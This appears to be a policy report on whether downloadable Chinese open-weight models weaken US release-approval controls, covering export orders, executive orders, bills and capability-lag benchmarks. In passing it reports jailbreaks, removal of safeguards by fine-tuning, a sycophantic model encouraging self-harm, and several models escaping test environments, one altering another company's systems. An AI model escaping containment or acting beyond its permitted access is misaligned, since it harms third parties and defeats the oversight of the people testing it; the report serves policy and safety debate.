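# Could Chinese AI and open-weight releases undermine US approval of frontier models?

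## What release approval and open weights are, and how the argument runs

In June 2026 the US government began to limit who could use the newest American AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by the end of the month the administration had reversed that order but put limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Four days after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download for free.

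A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may help a user break into computer systems or, as some developers fear, make a biological weapon. These dangers are the main argument for government checks before release. Chinese companies have kept publishing capable models since DeepSeek's first success in January 2025, although observers have predicted all along that Beijing would stop them, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* If anyone can download a model about as capable as a restricted US one, the checks may achieve little. And if the checks drive customers abroad, the losses may be greater than Washington is willing to accept. These two arguments rest on different premises, though people often conflate them.

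### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, and its 1.51 terabytes of files fit on one ordinary external hard drive (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Running a model of this size takes specialised hardware, but some smaller open-weight models run on a personal device.

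The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, often on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, train it further or pass it on. Many people loosely call such models "open source", though most of these developers keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But the weights are what matter for control, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues, because whoever has them can put the model to new purposes.

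A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same if someone found a similar fault in its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A developer can stop hosting a model, which makes it much harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

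Two cases from June 2026 show the contrast more starkly. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m., and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that it was removing both models for every customer. No government, Chinese or American, could withdraw GLM-5.2 from every user once its weights were out. Licence terms don't restore that control either. Zhipu chose the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and developers who do prohibit certain uses have trouble enforcing their terms. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms explicitly prohibited this.

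Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to avoid. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who abuse the service. Someone running a private copy has no account to close and can leave out the filters, which are separate programs. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make removal burdensome. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to weaken or remove safeguards.

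Closed models can still be misused, because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its own refusals. Anthropic said in June that it suspected no provider could yet rule them out. The developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice an attack and respond, and Anthropic retains customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to help it do so. Freedom from safeguards can also help people with legitimate aims. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

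### What counts as release approval

Release approval is a rule or practice under which a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for it in June 2026, basing his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the safety of American aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory tests by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls the two sharply different because the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block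 releases.

US federal policy does not formally require approval before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The government can therefore review a model's capabilities before release, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

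It is debatable how voluntary the review is in practice. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that declines risks export controls. The June order to Anthropic partly supports this view. It required a licence for exports to foreign persons, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that expects such an order has reason to wait for the government's agreement before releasing a model. If developers routinely waited, the review would amount to an approval requirement even without a statute.

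Transparency laws require less of developers than release approval does. The American examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei describes the idea behind them as having developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. The developer still decides whether to release a model. Liability applies after someone has suffered harm and gone to court. The United States has no federal statute on liability for harm done by AI models, and Graylin and Rosenwasser describe law taking shape through lawsuits, including Florida's against OpenAI over a "defective product".

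A freely downloadable Chinese model might undermine a US refusal to approve an American model's release, because the public could get the capability anyway. It can't undermine disclosure duties or lawsuits in the same way, because they don't block public access to a capability in advance. The dispute is therefore mainly about approval, and about voluntary review when it is backed by a threat.

### The bypass argument

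To bypass a restriction, in this debate, is to obtain the restricted capability from a model that the restriction does not reach. The bypass argument holds that approval fails at its own purpose:

1. Chinese models will soon have the capabilities that approval holds back.
2. The developers of those models will publish the weights.
3. US law cannot keep the weights from the people who would misuse them.
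4. Restricting the equivalent American model then prevents little harm.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Hall the core of the argument in September 2026, saying that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable capabilities. The usual statement of the third premise comes from the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with. Peng says a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

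The argument depends on all of its first three premises. A Chinese company might match an American model but keep its own model on its servers and sell access, as American companies do, so there would be no weights to download. Or it might publish the weights, but US law might still make them hard to obtain or run. MacCarthy makes this second point in reply to Peng, arguing that most people would download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This reply doesn't cover facilities and companies abroad, for which MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China.

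"Soon" in the first premise is usually measured by the capability lag, which is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well on a stated test. Suppose that approval delays an American model by D months, and that Chinese weights of equal capability appear L months after the American model was ready. If nobody else offers the capability in the meantime, approval keeps it from the public for D or L months, whichever is shorter. With a one-month hold and a six-month lag, the American model is released five months before the Chinese one, so the bypass never happens. If approval is refused and the lag is the same, the protection lasts six months. The argument is therefore much stronger against long holds and refusals than against a 30-day review.

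This simple version assumes that L is fixed, but it may not be. Developers can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. They cannot distil a model they cannot access, so if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, holding back an American model would also delay its Chinese equivalent.

Premise 4 follows from the others only if a person who cannot get the American model would do about as much damage with the Chinese one, which equal test scores do not guarantee.

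### The competition argument

The second argument grants that approval might work and objects to the price:

5. Approval costs US developers time and customers.
6. That cost erodes the US lead in AI and political support for the controls.

Here the Chinese model can be worse than the American one, as long as customers find it adequate, cheap and safe from sudden withdrawal. Security officials worry that an open-weight release cannot be reversed, but these customers would see that as an advantage. In a June post, Zhipu presented its path as the alternative at a time when "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at models from outside the United States until Washington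 made clear how it would assess and approve American models.

The harm in premise 5 can arise in two ways. Mandatory testing delays a model's release to everyone, including Americans. A rule based on nationality may cause no delay at home, but it shows foreign buyers that they can lose access overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept the argument against nationality rules but reject it against testing. They point out that China already requires a security assessment and a filing before any public-facing AI service goes live, that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and that the Chinese industry has still moved fast.

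Premise 6 also joins two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The American lead might shrink while Washington keeps its controls, or politicians might drop the controls because they expect a loss that has not yet happened. Trump set a small precedent for the second case before he signed the June order on voluntary review, when he pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder US competitiveness (the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

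### The harms at stake

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because people have different harms in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The dispute over release approval concerns malicious use, malfunctions, and a harm outside the report's categories, the loss of national advantage.

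The bypass argument is about misuse by outsiders. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's network or make a pathogen will use whichever model works. If an equally useful model is free to download, it makes little difference to that person that the US government has held back another.

Another reason for approval is to prevent accidents, in which a model does damage that nobody asked for. The bypass argument does not apply to this reason, because the availability of a Chinese download does not make another model any safer to release. MacCarthy gives the case of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a security test, it reached the internet because the testing firm had set up the environment wrongly, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Open-weight models can have accidents too. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also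 escaped its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's site.

The competition argument concerns whether the United States stays ahead of China in a technology with military and economic importance. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei separates this concern from the other harms. His first fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He writes that this fear does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse and serious faults in the models themselves. For these risks, he thinks open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, whatever country they come from.

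A single measure can mix these aims. According to Anthropic, the government issued its June order because it believed someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a concern about misuse. Yet the order restricted access by nationality, shutting out Anthropic's own foreign employees while leaving American users, including malicious ones, free to use the model.

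## What US release controls cover and what they leave out

The June order to Anthropic was the most forceful of several measures that gave the US government influence over frontier models in 2026. Congress has not passed a law for this purpose. The administration has instead used testing agreements, an executive order, an unpublished framework, company pledges, and export-control powers that, in AI, had until then applied almost entirely to chips. These measures apply to a handful of American companies, mostly to their closed models, and place no requirements on developers in China.

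### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements that gave the government access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

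Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weakened or no safeguards, so testers can see what it would do for someone who bypassed its refusals. For an open-weight model, this is more informative than testing with safeguards in place, because anyone can remove the refusals after release.

NIST says the agreements are meant for sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to delay a release. A company that hasn't signed an agreement has no obligations to CAISI. Like anyone else, CAISI can download and test an open-weight model, but only after the weights are released.

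### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 added a procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking. An earlier draft, which Trump walked away from in May, would have given the government 90 days with each model, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts. The signed version allows up to 30. The order sets out these steps:

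1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
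4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage lasts, so a public release could be delayed by more than a month even if the government keeps to its 30 days.

Much of the rest of the order is about using that time. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. This head start can be useful even if everyone gets the same capability later.

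The order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen but was ordinary at hacking would not meet it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, in the sense of aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order also does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models or mention foreign developers.

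The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement applies only to the section on the voluntary framework. A later section preserves the authority departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after the order was issued.

### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic had already done much of what the June order describes. It gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The dispute began over a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon workable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill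 Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports the company's account, which is that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If that is right, anyone shut out of Fable 5 could have got that capability from another American company, without needing a Chinese model.

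The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which it can use to notify a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreign nationals from every country. US permanent residents were exempt, but they also lost access in the worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check who its users were.

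It is doubtful whether the law allows this. The letter treated sending the model out of the country as an export, along with releasing it to a foreign national inside the country, which the rules call a "deemed export". But someone who uses a closed model never receives the weights or the code. Commerce's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

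Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, so letting a rival query a model amounts to handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make model access a controlled release. Commerce could also reply that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it fits a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

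In both analyses, a model's weights are the clearest case of an exportable technology, so Commerce would have a better argument for stopping an American company from sending weights abroad than it had for stopping foreigners from typing prompts. But the rules also exempt widely disseminated software, and that exemption would probably cover weights anyone can download. Export law might therefore give Commerce some control over an American open-weight model before publication but very little afterwards.

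Commerce lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the government had to win the argument about access. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. *Fable's return and fallout* records that Commerce let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing "significant progress" in the negotiations. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports. His letter, quoted in Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026), credited steps that Anthropic had taken "in close coordination with the US government". Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

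The restriction lasted 19 days, so even a one-month lag would have prevented Chinese open-weight models from undermining it. GLM-5.2 was released during the restriction, but it would have undermined it only if it had the capabilities the government feared in Fable 5.

Restrictions soon extended beyond Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, but by the end of the month the administration had put limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This makes it harder to see the June order purely as a quarrel with Anthropic, although the company was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk.

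### The August framework and its exemption

In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and showed it to companies in staff-level meetings. The White House does not plan to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out that this leaves companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments guessing at the rules. Most of what the public knows about the framework's terms comes from people briefed on those meetings.

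According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", but many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

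The framework leaves open models out of its definition of the models it covers, and separately provides that nothing in it should count as restricting open models after their release. The first exemption matters more because it lets an American developer publish the weights of a model at the frontier of hacking ability without first offering the government a chance to examine it. The second exemption alone would concede little, since nobody can recall published weights anyway. The June order did not require the administration to exempt open models from the definition, because the order's threshold depends on what a model can do and not on how the developer distributes it. The administration chose this exemption when rapid Chinese advances had reopened the argument over open models.

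Review before release would be most useful for the models the framework exempts, because their developers cannot withdraw them if someone later discovers a danger.

### The September accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September that contained four commitments but no dates. The dates were added in December, after the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

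Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single model. The pledges have one advantage over the August framework because they apply to companies rather than to a category of closed models. An auditor reviewing a company's safety controls could in principle also review how it decides to publish weights. But none of the commitments with deadlines requires a company to get anyone's consent before a release.

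### Whether this amounts to approval

The administration formally maintains that it does not license AI models, and the text of the June order supports this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's measures together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. It adds that experts across the political spectrum agree. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, makes a similar judgement in passing, describing a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

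The Fable 5 episode supports only part of this. Anthropic showed the government its model before launching it, and the government intervened after the launch. That is more a power to recall models than to approve them. It also depends heavily on the developer's cooperation, because the legal theory behind it is weak and no company with a flagship model has yet forced the government to defend it in court. But a company may have good reasons not to fight even a case it would win. Anthropic complied at once with an order it considered mistaken, and got its models back by negotiating.

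The present system works almost like an approval requirement for the flagship closed models of a few American companies, but it lacks most of what a licensing statute would normally contain, such as a published threshold and a route of appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also notes that Washington has no settled, published procedure for cutting off a company's model. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". The framework does not require approval for open-weight models, even in this loose sense.

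The government's holds have lasted weeks, and the models it held competed most closely with other closed American models. This limits what Chinese releases could undermine at present.

### Three bills that would make approval formal

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

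| Bill | Who tests | Who can block | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding the approval that a release requires | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft; emergency halts almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |
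| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order in the July version | July 2026 bill, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised |

MONITOR comes closest to the release approval Amodei proposed. A developer would need permission for each advanced model, so the model would stay unreleased if the government did nothing. Under an emergency power, the model would come out unless an official acted in time.

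FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, a new office would license the independent verifiers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

SAFE would regulate companies' internal work the most. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Because this liability provision deals with accidents,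 the availability of downloadable Chinese models doesn't weaken the case for it.

SAFE is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the power to halt a model as an emergency authority for "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. The bill's main weakness is timing, because most of its requirements would not apply until July 2028 even if the president signed it in January 2027.

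In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a fourth bill, which would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the other three bills, the draft would override state AI laws. The main disagreement was over who should run the tests, according to the Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

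The reach of each of these bills depends on its definitions. FRONTIER's July version defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as "any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model or begun to. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also lists higher tiers for companies that spend more on AI development. These definitions cover developers whether or not they publish their weights, and include foreign developers that do business in interstate or foreign commerce.

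The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude more models than the definition of a developer does. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Training a model that uses 40 billion weights at a time on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7 per cent of the threshold. A company that trained efficiently, or distilled from someone else's model, could therefore build a quite capable model without becoming a frontier developer under the bill. The NSA's test under the June order avoids this problem because it measures what a model can do.

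### One capability in three models

Suppose three developers are each about to release a model with the same advanced hacking ability. One is an American company with a closed model, one is an American company that plans to publish its model's weights, and one is a Chinese company that also plans to publish its model's weights.

The existing and proposed US controls can all apply to a closed American model. CAISI tests the model if the developer has an agreement. Under the August framework, the developer can offer it to the government for up to 30 days, then to the trusted partners, and then to the public. If officials object and the developer goes ahead, Commerce can send a letter like the one in June, whatever its legal merits, and the developer can comply by switching the model off. MONITOR would require the developer to wait for approval. SAFE would put government testers on site before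 the model was finished. An emergency order under either SAFE or FRONTIER would work, because the developer controls every copy in use.

The American open-weight model has the same ability but receives much less scrutiny. Its developer may let CAISI test it before release, but the August framework does not cover it. Commerce could try sending an export letter before publication. It would have a better legal argument than it had against Anthropic, but the letter would go against the spirit of the exemption. After publication, an emergency order could make the developer stop hosting the weights or training a successor, but it could not remove copies that others had already downloaded. Requiring approval in advance would therefore be more useful for this model than for the closed one, if Congress chose to apply the requirement to published weights.

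Nearly every step fails for the Chinese model because no one is in a position to carry it out. The developer has no agreement with CAISI and has signed no accord. Even if the company volunteered its model, the August framework would exclude it for being open. Export controls don't apply because they govern what leaves the United States, and these weights are coming in. As worded, the July version of FRONTIER could cover a Chinese company that sells to foreign customers if its training run was large enough, but an American verifier would need the company's cooperation to examine the model before release. SAFE's evaluators would need to work in China. Even if a law like MONITOR made the release unapproved, the files would still be online.

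American companies that host the Chinese model are easier to reach, as MacCarthy points out. But the current release controls apply to developers, which leaves out companies that only run someone else's weights. FRONTIER's July definition has the same gap, since it covers whoever trained the model. The bill does, however, count any later "substantial modification" towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so an American company that trained a Chinese model much further might become a frontier developer itself.

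## How close Chinese open-weight models are to the US frontier

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed American ones. The first premise of the bypass argument is that Chinese models will soon have the capabilities approval holds back. On those estimates, the premise is false if "soon" means within a 30-day review, but plausible if it means within a year. The estimates vary because evaluators use different tests and put different amounts of effort into drawing out what a model can do. Nearly all the estimates measure the gap from the day an American company releases a model, which may be months after the company finished it.

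### How scores become months

Evaluators usually measure a new open-weight model's lag by counting the months since a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method in June 2026 to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the leading closed model, Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag did not show when a Chinese model would reach that score.

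In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI combines benchmarks into these scores with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students on exam questions of varying difficulty. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap therefore makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so V4 Pro would solve about 7 per cent of the tasks on which GPT-5.5 had an even chance.

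Converting points into months is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general capability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps. The scores are also imprecise: Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models of the spring, ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

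### Results on hacking and general ability

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models at hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, American models four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's internal tests through most of 2025, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

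UK AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the American frontier in hacking. The institute gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

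CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those results imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in hacking.

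Epoch AI later built a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026, matched the score the best closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier.

| Evaluator | Model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
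| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | About 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
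| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to place. The company launched it on 16 July 2026 and has since published the weights, TechInformed reports. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it shows a large gap in ability. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and requires it to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading US models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

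In The Last Ones, the strongest US models got through an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. Their simulation has no defenders and does not penalize models for setting off alarms.

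### Why the same model gets different lags

These figures are compatible because a model can lag by different amounts on different tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, slightly above the 95.0 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. An evaluator who tested mostly mathematics would find almost no lag. When the leading models all score close to 100 on a test, even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in scores. This is also a problem for the claim in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap has shrunk to around 3 per cent.

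Long tasks tend to widen the gap because errors accumulate. In a simplified version of The Last Ones, where all 32 steps are equally hard and any failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeded at 93 per cent of steps would complete the attack about one time in ten, compared with about two times in three for a model that succeeded at 98.7 per cent. Those completion rates are close to the actual rates of Kimi K3 and the best closed models respectively, so a modest difference in reliability could account for much of the gap. Real models can retry a step, but errors still accumulate in any long job where some mistakes are hard to undo.

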